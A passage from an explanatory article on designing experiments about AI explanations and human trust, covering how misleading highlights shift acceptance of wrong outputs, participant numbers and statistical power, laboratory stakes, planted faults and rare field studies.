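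The explanation method can itself fail. Suppose it produces misleading highlights for two of the faulty system's eight wrong outputs. People accept 10 percent of the wrong outputs with faithful highlights and 70 percent of those with misleading ones, which averages to the 25 percent in the table. Without explanations, they accept 50 percent of either kind, so faithful highlights lower acceptance by 40 percentage points and misleading ones raise it by 20. At those rates, highlights help people reject wrong outputs overall as long as fewer than two-thirds are misleading.

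### The cost in participants

This design needs many more people than a simple comparison. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing two groups takes about 63 people in each, or 126 in total. This design instead tests whether real explanations widen the difference between two systems by half a point more than a placebo does. That test uses four averages, each with its own sampling error, so it takes about 126 people per group, or 756 across all six groups. An effect of 2 points, as in the invented example, would need only about ten people per group, but real effects on trust are usually much smaller.

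Researchers can recruit fewer participants by having each one examine both systems in random order. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, detecting the half-point effect takes 63 people per display, or 189 in total. However, someone who finds a fault in the first system will probably look for one in the second.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, used a similar design but had only 15 participants. Each reviewed loan applications with two AIs, one about 90 percent accurate and the other about 65 percent, under one of four explanation conditions, so each condition had about four people. Sunny states that the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects at the 1 percent significance level. By the standard formula, detecting a medium effect (half a standard deviation) at that level would take about 50 people even for the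 simplest comparison, between each person's ratings of the two AIs, and about 95 per group to compare two explanation conditions. Average trust ranged from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. These averages combine ratings of both AIs, so they can't show whether the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

### Laboratory stakes and planted faults

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, most studies of reliance recruit crowd workers. Losing 10 cents in such a study is very different from missing a case of pneumonia. Miller replies that small losses are still losses, citing research in which one-dollar stakes changed people's decisions in online economic games. In a game-based experiment from his own laboratory, some participants created a leaderboard, and others then asked to play again without pay. But he warns against inferring from such experiments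 that people can trust a system with serious decisions.

Higher stakes would probably change the size of the effects. People with more to lose may read more carefully, so an empty explanation should reassure them less. They may also find more faults without help, which would reduce the benefit of a good explanation.

Researchers who plant faults can choose ones that suit their method. Highlighted words, for example, are well suited to exposing a shortcut that consists of words but may do little to expose mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps similarly revealed a shortcut better than other faults. Researchers still need a known fault to tell whether a diagnosis is correct, but they can avoid favouring their method by letting someone outside the team choose the faults and by including several kinds, preferably copied from systems that failed in use.

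Faults are also more common in experiments than in most workplaces. In the email study, half the systems are faulty, and 77.5 percent of reports are correct with the method that informs, compared with 55 percent with the method that reassures. If only one system in ten were faulty, and people judged faulty and working systems as accurately as before, the figures would be 79.5 and 75 percent, and the advantage would shrink from 22.5 points to 4.5. The smaller advantage could still matter, since missing a fault may do far more harm than a false alarm.

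Studies of professionals at work avoid some of these problems, but they are rare. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that about 5 percent of XAI evaluations test explanations with real users doing real tasks. The eight participants in their study each worked through about 12 hours of recordings, which would be hard to arrange for 189 professionals.

Miller adds that researchers can't truly measure an explanation's effect on trust in the field if they can't vary the system's trustworthiness there. This may be slightly too strict. Suppose a hospital updates its X-ray system and an audit later finds that the new version makes more errors. If doctors who saw explanations had started to overrule the system more often after the update, while doctors without explanations hadn't, that would be some evidence that the explanations informed them. It would be weaker than evidence from an experiment,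 because the two groups may also have differed in experience or in the patients they saw.
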